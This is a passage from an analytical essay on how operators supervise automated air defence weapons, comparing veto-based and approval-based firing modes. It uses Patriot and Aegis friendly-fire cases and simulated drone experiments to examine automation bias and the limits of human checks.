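Experience should help because, according to Hawley and colleagues, highly skilled people need less time to rebuild their picture of a situation after an interruption. But Hawley and colleagues estimated in their 2006 training report that a US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months for the same job, and American air traffic controllers 28 to 40. These figures suggest that the US Army expected unusually inexperienced people to do something that even experts find hard.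 The figures don't prove that Israeli crews are better at stopping wrong shots.

### Deciding whether to step in

Dekker and Woods studied how experts make this decision. Their group included four air traffic controllers averaging nearly 14 years' experience, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group worked under proposed rules that would let pilots choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions. The researchers also printed pages from imaginary future handbooks.

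In the incident described most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio. Its altitude reporting also fails, just after it reports starting a climb. The group could not agree on where it would go next. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to fly to a holding point. The flight plan showed it was heading for its home base.

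The controllers then considered what to do, starting with the strongest measure. One wanted to take charge of every incoming aircraft at once, but others said this would cause a "mad scramble". Asking all pilots to announce their manoeuvres would flood the controllers with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft might push them into the path of those behind. A general warning would help little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own collision displays.

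Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. If controllers step in early, they do not yet know which aircraft will be affected, so they have to restrict many on little evidence. If they wait, they have better evidence, but they have to take detailed control of a few aircraft with hardly any time left. Supervisors at a Dutch steel plant had a similar problem in the 1970s. They were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic controls and often let faults get worse.

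An alarm that tells the controller when to step in does not solve this, because someone has to choose the threshold at which it goes off. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off before there is a clear problem, and if it is high, the controller has to take over when the problem is already under way. Dekker and Woods argue that the alarm only replaces the controller's decision about when to step in with a decision about where to set the threshold.

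The group in the study was small and discussed a still picture of the radar display, without a hard time limit. The study is good at showing why experts hesitate, but it cannot show how often they would fail in real traffic. Dekker and Woods's claim that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma goes further than their experiment, which did not compare trained and untrained groups.

### From air traffic to weapons

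Dekker and Woods's distinction between an anomaly and an exception explains much of the controllers' trouble. Everyone immediately saw the anomaly, the aircraft with the dead radio. But the controllers never determined whether there was also an exception, because they could not tell whether the pilots nearby were coping.

The distinction matters even more for weapons, because a battery can mishandle an ordinary situation. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the F/A-18 was doing anything strange when it was hit. An operator who waits for something odd in the sky would miss this kind of error, because the fault is entirely in how the system handles its tracks.

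But the controllers were supervising people, so they could ask a pilot or an airline what was going on, and a pilot in trouble could ask for help. A Patriot operator can query the computer, but the answer comes from the same software that may have made the mistake. An independent source, such as another radar or a friendly pilot on the radio, is much more useful.

The double bind applies fairly well here. A commander can act early by taking the whole battery out of automatic mode, but has to justify giving up fast protection before anything has gone wrong. An operator can act late by putting a hold on one track, with better evidence but only seconds left. In either case, a mistaken intervention is more serious than in air traffic control, where it usually means delays, because a mistaken veto can let a missile through.

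The controllers had many options, while an operator in the last few seconds before a launch has one chance to stop or allow it. The operator's choice is simpler, but the controllers failed to agree even though they could talk for as long as they liked.

Alarms have another weakness in weapons. An alert that sounds when a track matches the computer's criteria poorly would catch doubtful cases, but it would miss errors in which the track matches the criteria well. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so such an alert might well not have sounded.

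Crews may also find it hard to learn when to intervene. After consulting practitioners, Dekker and Woods suggested that a late intervention often leaves people thinking "that was close", so they step in earlier the next time. But an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was necessary, and people may gradually go back to waiting. A crew that takes its battery out of automatic mode early has the same problem unless it records what the computer would have fired at. Aegis crews get this information when they test their doctrine with the firing key at red.

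The typical error under management by exception is therefore a wrong shot that nobody stops. The human failure is easy to overlook because the error can happen without anyone at the console doing anything. The risk is also easy to overlook beforehand. Hawley complains that officials consider the requirement for human control met with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

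### Too many vetoes

Making operators more suspicious, the obvious remedy, can also go wrong. In a saturation attack, a crew that interferes too much, or is "too closely on-the-loop" in Hawley's words, could lose the battle by holding back shots that the computer had correctly chosen.

Suppose a battery announces 20 shots, 18 at missiles and 2 at friendly aircraft, and every shot that goes ahead hits. A trusting operator vetoes 5 percent of the shots at missiles and half of the shots at aircraft. On average, 0.9 missiles get through and 1 friendly aircraft is lost. A suspicious operator vetoes 25 percent of the shots at missiles and 90 percent of the shots at aircraft. Average friendly losses fall to 0.2 aircraft, but 4.5 missiles get through. Compared with the trusting operator, the suspicious one saves 0.8 aircraft and lets 3.6 more missiles through, which is 4.5 more missiles for every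 aircraft saved.

If the same 20 shots were aimed at 10 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, the suspicious operator would save 4 aircraft and let through only 2 more missiles. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on what is in the air, and a habit that works in a ballistic missile raid could be disastrous in crowded airspace when there is little enemy activity.

Operators cannot easily adjust their trust this precisely. Research cited in the 2005 primer by Hawley and colleagues shows that trust recovers slowly after automation fails, so a crew that has just seen a bad classification may veto too much in the next raid. Specific warnings can help. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, cited in the 2006 report by Hawley and colleagues, found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand where and why it fails. They also found that automation less than 75 percent reliable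 is worse than none.

For Patriot, this would mean telling crews which kinds of aircraft the computer tends to mistake for missiles, and letting them practise on those cases. An operator could then let the system fire at a track falling steeply from high altitude but check anything that resembles a jet descending toward a friendly base.

Hawley argues that firing unless vetoed leaves operators in what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The system is not reliable enough to work without people, but it does so much that people are badly placed to correct it. Hawley objects to using near-autonomous fire where the computer is likely to be confused and expecting the operator to compensate. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could reliably judge when to trust or overrule the system, and called for much more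 research on the question.

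## What firing only on approval does to the operator

Management by consent makes it easier to stop a wrong shot. The system waits for an answer, so the operator doesn't have to notice that a shot is coming or act before a countdown ends. That leaves three of the five steps a veto requires: suspecting that the shot is wrong, finding evidence and deciding against it. An operator who manages each step nine times out of ten will refuse 73 percent of wrong shots, compared with 59 percent under management by exception. If an unresolved doubt is enough to keep the operator from approving the shot, only the first of these three steps matters and the figure rises to 90 percent.

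Requiring approval also keeps the operator involved in the battle. An operator who has to look at every track before the battery can fire is likely to know which aircraft are nearby and which mode the battery is in, and has less catching up to do when something unusual appears.

But these figures hold only if the operator suspects nine in ten wrong shots. If approving has become a habit and the operator suspects only two in ten, consent stops at most 20 percent of wrong shots. The habit is hard to spot from outside, because the operator still looks at the screen and presses the button every time.

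### How approval becomes a reflex

Billings warned in 1991 that pilots' consent could become perfunctory. To see what that would mean for a weapon, suppose 20 of every 1,000 shots a computer recommends are wrong. A discerning operator who approves 99 percent of the right shots and 20 percent of the wrong ones makes 974 approvals, 4 of them wrong. A reflexive operator who approves the same share of right shots but 97 percent of the wrong ones makes 990 approvals, 19 of them wrong. The reflexive operator's approval is almost worthless as a check, yet the two totals differ by less than 2 percent. A commander who looked only at how often each operator agreed with the computer would struggle to tell them apart.

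Part of the problem is that the computer has already labelled the track hostile, ranked it and picked a launcher before the operator sees the request. The operator then has to decide whether to fire at this missile, when the more useful question may be whether the track is a missile at all.

Agreeing is also quicker, since pressing the button takes about a second and a proper check might take 15 seconds or a minute. An operator who holds fire during an attack may have to explain why, but few people ask an operator to justify following the computer's advice when the shot turns out well.

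Bode and Watts argue that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say the speed of the systems, the task's complexity and the demands on the crew can together prevent real deliberation, so human control loses its significance even when a person takes part in the decision. They also worry that militaries have gradually come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to. Their argument applies to both modes, but it matters more for management by consent because approving an attack can look like controlling it.

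### Thirty pilots, eight descents

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether people who must approve an automated action can tell when it is wrong. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to aircraft. The pilots had to decide whether to let the automation do what it proposed. The study examined how time pressure, display design and the type of problem affected those decisions.

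Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the controller's clearance combined incompatible goals, such as crossing a point at a height and a speed that the aircraft could not reach together. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation carried it out inappropriately. For example, when a pilot accepted a lower altitude, the flight computer might also delete a speed limit further along the route.

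The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when time was short, so they did not stop the automation. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts caused by how the automation carried out the clearance, and most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter trace these failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Even a conscientious pilot who reads everything on the display can approve the wrong action if the display doesn't make the action's consequences clear. Telling operators to be more careful would help with approving without thinking but do little for this problem, which calls for better displays and a better understanding of the machine.

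The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 closely fits the finding about automation that does more than expected. The Patriot batteries were operating under management by exception, but the tactical director made the same kind of mistake as the pilots, authorizing one step without realizing that the system would take another.

Missile crews might catch more or fewer errors than the pilots did in the simulated airliner. Each of the eight descents contained a conflict, so the pilots met problems far more often than a Patriot crew meets a wrong recommendation, and people generally find rare problems harder to catch. But a weapons operator knows that a mistake may kill someone and might check more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that trained professionals can approve actions they would have rejected had they understood them, but it can't show how often missile crews do so.

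### "Trusting the system without question"

Patriot crews before 2003 had little encouragement to withhold approval. In his 2007 review, Hawley describes an organizational culture that emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had strengthened that culture.

In the example of track 41, the operator had 60 seconds to decide. An operator who approves after five seconds gives up 55 seconds in which the aircraft might turn, another radar might identify it or headquarters might call. Sometimes there is a good reason to approve early, such as leaving time for a second interceptor, but doing so habitually loses much of the benefit of requiring approval.

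The training made the habit worse. Boards of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized it for favouring "rote drills" over high-level judgment. Hawley writes that units taught air battle operations much as they taught crews to set up the equipment, as routines to master. He says crews then think they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines, and he calls this "experiosclerosis", a term from the researchers Klein and Pierce.

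The Army's evaluations reinforced this belief because they measured only whether crews performed the drills satisfactorily. If every recommendation in a drill is correct, an operator who approves everything gets a perfect score and probably finishes first. An evaluator could detect reflexive approval only by including some recommendations that the crew should refuse.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both battery and battalion. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. But Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. Designers had left them to "take care of" whatever tasks the computer could not handle, without working out what those tasks would be or whether a person could reasonably do them.

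Hawley considers human control effective only if soldiers really make the final decision to fire, rather than uncritically accepting the computer's recommendation. A battery in semi-automatic mode could fail that test on every shot. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". I think the training recommendation was at least as important, because adding an approval step would have changed little if crews had kept agreeing with the computer out of habit.

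Hawley's team based its diagnosis on interviews, documents from the boards of inquiry, and observation of training and operations. This evidence convincingly explains why crews might approve a wrong shot, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Wrong approvals and late approvals

Operators who must approve each shot typically err by approving a wrong shot or by approving a right one too late. Trying to avoid one error tends to cause the other.

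Suppose a battery requests approval for 20 shots during a raid, 18 at missiles and 2 at friendly aircraft. The requests come in random order, the operator has four minutes to answer them all, and every shot fired hits. A quick operator spends 5 seconds on each request and finishes all 20 in 100 seconds, but spots only half of the friendly aircraft. A careful operator spends 15 seconds on each and spots 90 percent of the friendly aircraft, but runs out of time after 16 requests. Neither refuses a shot at a missile.

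| | Friendly aircraft lost, on average | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quick operator, four minutes | 1.0 | 0 |
| Careful operator, four minutes | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Careful operator, five minutes | 0.2 | 0 |

With four minutes, the careful operator lets through more than four missiles for every aircraft saved, so a crew under heavy attack has a sensible reason to speed up. With five minutes, the careful operator is clearly better. A crew that learns to approve quickly in a raid like this may keep doing so on a quiet night, when there is plenty of time and most of the aircraft are friendly.

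Other people can also delay the operator's approval, for example if a lookout's report goes astray, as on USS Stark, or if headquarters is slow to answer. Because the weapon fires only on approval, the incoming missile then gets through even if everyone involved would have agreed to fire.

### The approval step in combat

When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's captain authorized the shot, and its Aegis combat system did not decide to fire. Discussions of autonomous weapons often bring up the case. Bode and Watts, for example, include it among four in which air defence systems with automated features brought down aircraft.

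The machine does not seem to have shaped this decision as it did the Patriot crew's decision to fire at the Tornado. The ship's own data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The captain therefore approved the shot based on a false account that came largely from other people. Requiring his approval could not correct the error, because he believed that account too.

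**USS Gettysburg.** The US Navy has published much more about a similar mistake on another Aegis cruiser. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The cruiser fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, puts both launches within about a minute. The first crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The second missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

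The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist lists several reasons: the watch was changing, the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, its IFF equipment was malfunctioning, and the watch team had a poor grasp of the plan for the night's air strikes, including when the aircraft would come back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so they had no reason to distrust the lack of a friendly reply. Investigators nevertheless found "multiple data points" that should have led the operators to identify the aircraft as friendly.

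Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticized the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Press accounts of the heavily redacted investigation don't name the Aegis setting, but it was almost certainly management by consent, because the investigators blamed the captain's decision to engage.

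Other people could have stopped the shots. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command summary *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is making a mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide forceful backup.

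Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. He writes that one operator on the cruiser had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the ship lost track of it. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for the cruiser to act on it. Eyer relied on unnamed people with partial knowledge, so the details are uncertain, but they fit the Navy's finding about backup.

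Eyer also describes the relationship between the admiral and the cruiser as "command by negation". The admiral, or a staff officer called the battle watch captain, follows the battle and may overrule the ship. Gettysburg's captain therefore managed the weapon by consent, but the admiral's staff managed the captain by exception, so the captain's decision stood if they said nothing.

That second check failed too. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. But the launches were about a minute apart, so the admiral would have had little time to work out what was happening, which is the usual difficulty with a veto.

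Equipment problems contributed to the shootdown. A Navy officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Better information might well have saved the jet even if the captain's habits had stayed the same.

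Much less is public about the three American F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti forces shot down during the Iran war, on the night of 1 March 2026 (US Eastern time). All six crew members survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery on the ground. Within days, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. According to EurAsian Times, the newspaper cited a US official who said one pilot had launched three missiles.

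If that version is right, a person fired each missile, and the pilot may have repeated one misidentification three times. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. It is still unclear whether a controller on the ground identified the targets or authorized the shots. If a ground battery fired instead, its engagement mode is unknown. The case therefore isn't yet evidence for or against either mode.

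An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft in a preliminary assessment. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the US military's first public explanation. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet. But *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

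Central Command's statement does not identify the type of aircraft that fired or the person who approved the shot. It mentions earlier Iranian drone and missile threats in the area, so the crew or controller may have been expecting an attack, but that is a guess until the full investigation is finished.

Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also announced that day that the Pentagon would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which he defined as the engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. Like the old term, the new one does not distinguish between the two engagement logics. It would apply both when an operator approves a shot at a friendly jet and when a computer fires at one while nobody objects. The term is also an awkward fit for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, because by Hawley's account the battery was never aiming at the jet.

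### The chance to refuse

Defenders of management by consent can fairly reply that an approval step leaves room for refusal, even if operators don't always use it. The combat cases include no clear example of a refusal. The closest is a third F/A-18 that Gettysburg tracked but did not fire at. Someone may have refused the shot, or the crew may have realized its earlier mistake, but the published accounts don't include a reason.

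The lack of examples is weak evidence that refusals are rare. Investigators study shootdowns, but usually not cases where an aircraft survived because an operator hesitated. Suppose one force's computers recommend 100 shots at friendly aircraft and its operators refuse 90, while another force's computers recommend 10 and its operators refuse none. Both forces would shoot down 10 friendly aircraft, and the public might never hear of the 90 refusals. An analyst could tell the two forces apart only if each recorded what its computers recommended as well as what it fired at.

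Olson and Sarter's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew where every conflict was. The pilots often but not always missed conflicts, and they did better with more time and when the fault was in the clearance itself. This supports a modest version of the reply, that an approval step probably stops some wrong shots, mainly those whose faults the operator can see and has time to think about. Some further support comes from the Patriot soldiers who said their training had made them unwilling to fire just because the system recommended it, though they were describing their own behaviour.

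Requiring consent can also prevent a wrong shot by delaying it, even if nobody refuses it. While the operator decides, the aircraft may change course, which might have saved the Tornado, or another unit may reply. The same delay can let a real missile through, so it helps most when the operator has a long time to decide.

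## Experiments that compare the two modes

To find out which mode leads to fewer mistakes, researchers need to give people the same task under both. Combat cases don't allow that comparison, because nobody can repeat the Tornado's descent with the battery in a different mode. The closest experiments mostly use simulated drones. One person supervises several aircraft while a computer does part of the work, and the researchers vary how much the computer does without the person's approval.

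### Four armed drones

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that attacked enemy air defences. Nine were US Air Force officers or officer trainees, and none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions with 19 targets to destroy. The quiet session contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, and the busy one contained 13.

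The researchers randomly assigned three people to each of four levels of computer support. At the lowest level, participants worked from a table of times. At the second, the computer drew the same schedule as a coloured timeline. At the third, it also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested delaying some of the attacks. At these three levels, participants had to arm and fire every weapon by hand. At the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself once a drone had reached its target at the scheduled time. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a countdown box appeared that let the operator veto the action.

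The experiment compares a veto with manual firing, and none of its four levels is really management by consent. Mitchell and colleagues left out approval (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) because they considered it similar to the veto (level 6), although the two have opposite defaults. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about operators who approve a prepared shot with one press.

The veto group did best on several measures. Across all groups, at least one drone was waiting for its operator for an average of nearly six minutes per session, mostly because the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. The veto group had the shortest waiting time. It also had the best grasp of what was currently happening, judging by how its members handled threats and idle drones, but was no better at anticipating what would happen next. Its overall score was the highest, but the lead was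 statistically significant only over the third level, and only in the busy session.

People using the veto had little attention to spare. They answered questions from their simulated commanders about as slowly as the people working from the table of times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the veto users needed extra mental effort to follow events they were not directly controlling.

### Eight wrong strikes

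Sometimes a red message, accompanied by a sound, cancelled a target that a drone was due to attack, and the operator had to prevent the strike. Each participant nominally faced two such cancellations in the quiet session and three in the busy one. Across all participants, operators wrongly destroyed one cancelled target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones, a total of eight out of about 60.

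The difference between quiet and busy sessions was statistically significant, but the difference between the levels of support was not (p = 0.878). If the level of support had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large in almost nine experiments out of ten.

Mitchell and colleagues still describe a trend. The people at the lowest level, who fired by hand from the table of times, hit the most cancelled targets. The veto group came next, and the two middle groups tied for the fewest. But there were only eight wrong strikes in total, so the veto group made at most three more than either middle group. With nine chances each in the busy session, a gap as large as three to none would appear about one time in five even if the two levels were equally safe.

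The three members of the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times out of a nominal 15 chances over both sessions, which suggests about two wrong strikes, or 13 percent. The rate for all 12 participants together was also 13 percent. The veto group's figure is a rough estimate because the number of chances varied with how each person managed the drones, and Mitchell and colleagues write that the group failed to veto "several times".

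The operator used the veto box in only 5 of the 13 cases. In the other 8, the operator removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a sign that participants understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. An analyst who counted only veto-button presses would therefore underestimate how often people intervene.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, interpret the veto group's mistakes as possible automation bias. They think participants let the computer handle arming and firing without checking its actions against the latest orders. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a mistaken action has severe consequences, such as releasing a weapon, even if it improves overall performance. They consider higher automation more suitable for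 reconnaissance.

This experiment gives only weak support to their recommendation, though it may still be right. The people who fired by hand without a timeline made the most wrong strikes, and they had no automatic firing to trust. Mitchell and colleagues offer two explanations. These people had developed a routine for scanning the screens, which helped them cope but became so automatic that they may have fired as part of it. They may also have been too busy to react, since there was usually little time between the cancellation and the strike. Manual control does not by itself prevent this mistake, because operators can apparently fire out of habit, much as others let a computer fire.

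### Other comparisons

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had earlier obtained a different ranking. In their simulation, one person used up to four drones to find targets under manual control, consent or exception, with computer advice of varying quality. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) write in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that consent clearly outperformed both alternatives. Cummings and Mitchell report that participants were also most aware of the situation under consent, but Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) found no such difference between consent and exception in a follow-up.

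Cummings and Mitchell think both experiments are hard to interpret because a single automation setting covered several jobs: keeping each drone flying, navigating it, and managing its sensors and weapons. If people do better under consent, the benefit might come from approving routes rather than attacks. In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the support for managing the mission.

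*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared management by consent with management by exception in a drone simulator. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Reynolds found no significant differences among the groups in performance, workload or awareness of the situation. The result doesn't support the idea that experience in a cockpit or control tower prepares people better for this work, but it doesn't show that the groups were equally good either.

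Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2011) studied two linked jobs, assigning tasks to drones and then planning their routes. They set the automation of each job to low, where people made more of the selections themselves, or high, where the computer carried out many of the steps. These settings only loosely match consent and exception, but the experiment shows how people respond when a more automated system makes a mistake. Ruff and Calhoun report in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) that participants became complacent at the high setting, for instance missing a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. When the route planner was unreliable, people did better at the low setting.

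Participants also did better when both jobs had the same level of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors. Air defence systems often mix levels in this way, with automatic identification and manual approval of shots. The finding gives designers a reason to worry about that mixture, though routing drones is very different from identifying aircraft.

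In another experiment from the same laboratory, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) let participants change the automation setting of an image-analysis task whenever they liked. According to Ruff and Calhoun, highly extraverted people chose the setting that needed a response only to veto the computer's recommendation, while less extraverted people chose the one that required their consent. The correlation was very strong. If weapon crews behaved the same way, a battery's mode could depend partly on who was on shift, unless orders specified it.

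*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), the most recent of these comparisons, studied target recognition. Participants worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers, who then had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each participant tried four settings in varying order. In the manual setting, the drones found the soldiers and the participant classified them. In the advice setting, a drone suggested a classification and the participant selected one. In the consent setting, the drone's answer was already selected and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the setting called veto, the drone entered its answer, and the participant could review and change it afterwards.

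An answer under "veto" took effect immediately, so the setting was closer to level 7 on Sheridan's scale than to a countdown. All four settings controlled only the label, not the decision to fire, and an operator can correct a wrong label if there is still time before anyone fires. The experiment is therefore more relevant to Patriot's identification mode than to its engagement mode.

Rebensky and colleagues analysed 41 of the 49 people who completed the experiment. They excluded six as outliers, based on how much these participants said they trusted the drones and how often they took their own photographs, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. Excluding outliers is a common way to reduce noise, but here it may make consent and veto look safer than they are, because people who trust a machine far too much or too little are the ones a commander should worry about most.

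| Experiment | Task | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) | Finding targets with up to four drones | Manual, consent, exception | Consent best |
| Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) | Supervising several drones | Consent, exception | No difference |
| Mitchell and colleagues (2005) | Attacking targets with four drones | Manual firing with three kinds of aid; veto | Veto best overall; too few wrong strikes to rank the levels |
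| Reynolds (2009) | Operating a simulated drone | Consent, exception | No significant differences among groups |
| Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2011) | Assigning tasks and planning routes | Low and high automation | Matching settings best; complacency at the high setting |

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies' automation levels are matched. Cummings and Mitchell treat the third level in their experiment as the nearest match to the consent setting of Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, and note that it produced the worst performance instead of the best. But at that level the computer recommended only changes to the schedule and never recommended firing. Participants did badly because they became absorbed in rearranging the schedule and neglected the drones. This is good evidence against giving busy people too many options, but it hardly contradicts the earlier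 finding about consent.

The quality of the computer's recommendations can change which mode leads to fewer mistakes, even if operators behave the same way. Suppose operators who must approve each shot miss 5 percent of the correct recommendations because they are busy, and approve 20 percent of the wrong ones. With a veto, they miss none of the correct recommendations but let half of the wrong ones through. The table counts the mistakes in 1,000 recommendations.

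| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Mistakes under consent | Mistakes under exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 52 (50 missed shots, 2 wrong shots) | 5 wrong shots |
| 20 percent | 80 (40 missed shots, 40 wrong shots) | 100 wrong shots |

In this example, management by exception produces fewer mistakes as long as less than about 14 percent of the recommendations are wrong. If one wrong shot counts as much as ten missed ones, that threshold falls to about 1.6 percent. Mitchell and colleagues deducted points for wrong strikes, but their veto group might not have come first under a different penalty.

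People also change their behaviour as they learn how reliable the computer is. In an early test with the simulator that Calhoun and colleagues later used, participants took longer to plan routes under high automation because they were checking an imperfect aid. In the 2011 experiment, a run of correct routes made people less careful. Operators' speed and trust can therefore vary under the same setting, depending on how the computer has just performed.

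**Number of vehicles.** A veto saves the most time when the operator is short of it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a simple formula for the largest number of vehicles one person can handle:

number of vehicles = N/I + 1

N is the time a vehicle can manage alone and I is the time the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly for 90 seconds without help and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle ten drones. Cummings and Mitchell then add the time a vehicle spends waiting, W, before the operator gets to it:

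number of vehicles = N/(I + W) + 1

If each drone waits an average of 5 seconds, the limit falls from ten drones to seven. Even under management by exception, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them cut the limit predicted from the experiment's data by 36 percent. Automatic firing removes a task from the operator, but someone still has to notice when a drone needs a new route or its target is no longer valid.

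The number of vehicles doesn't explain much of the conflict between these experiments' results, since several of them used four drones. The pace of events probably matters more. In the quiet session of the 2005 experiment, people scored about equally well at every level of support, and differences appeared only when the researchers nearly doubled the number of unexpected events.

**The veto window.** Participants in the 2005 experiment had up to 30 seconds to stop an action, which is also the longest override time a Patriot crew could set under the 1987 manual. To stop the shot, the operator checking track 41 had to notice a ten-second countdown within two seconds, but could notice a 30-second countdown up to 22 seconds after it began. A veto may therefore work well in an experiment with a long window and hardly at all in one with a short window.

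Small experiments produce too few serious mistakes to compare the two modes. Suppose people let through 30 percent of wrong strikes under a veto and 15 percent with manual firing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 120 opportunities for a mistake in each group. At three opportunities per person, that is about 40 people per group, and Mitchell and colleagues had three people per group. With groups that small, a study could find "no significant difference" even if one mode were twice as dangerous as the other.

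If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, as might be realistic for a good system, the same comparison would need about 120,000 recommendations per group. Researchers can get more data by making the computer err more often, but participants then learn to expect errors.

Many of the people in these experiments were young and new to the task. More than half of Rebensky and colleagues' participants had never operated a drone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their participants were not experts and that more training could change the results significantly, and they call for a repeat of the experiment with highly trained people. With only three people at each level, one unusually careful or careless person could also change a group's ranking.

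### From drones to missile crews

The experiments suggest that automatic action reduces delays when one person has too much to do, and that people with a veto sometimes fail to use it even after a clear message to stop. People firing by hand sometimes fail to stop after such a message too. It is reasonable to expect all of this in a live air defence battery, but the experiments cannot show how often it would happen there.

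Participants in the 2005 experiment received a reliable message that the target was off the list, so they only had to connect the message with the right drone and act in time. They did not have to suspect the computer or look for evidence. USS Gettysburg's crew was in a somewhat similar position, if someone did announce over the radio that the jet was friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such message, and its screen showed the plane as a hostile missile. An experiment in which people always receive the correct information probably overestimates how many wrong shots a crew like that would stop.

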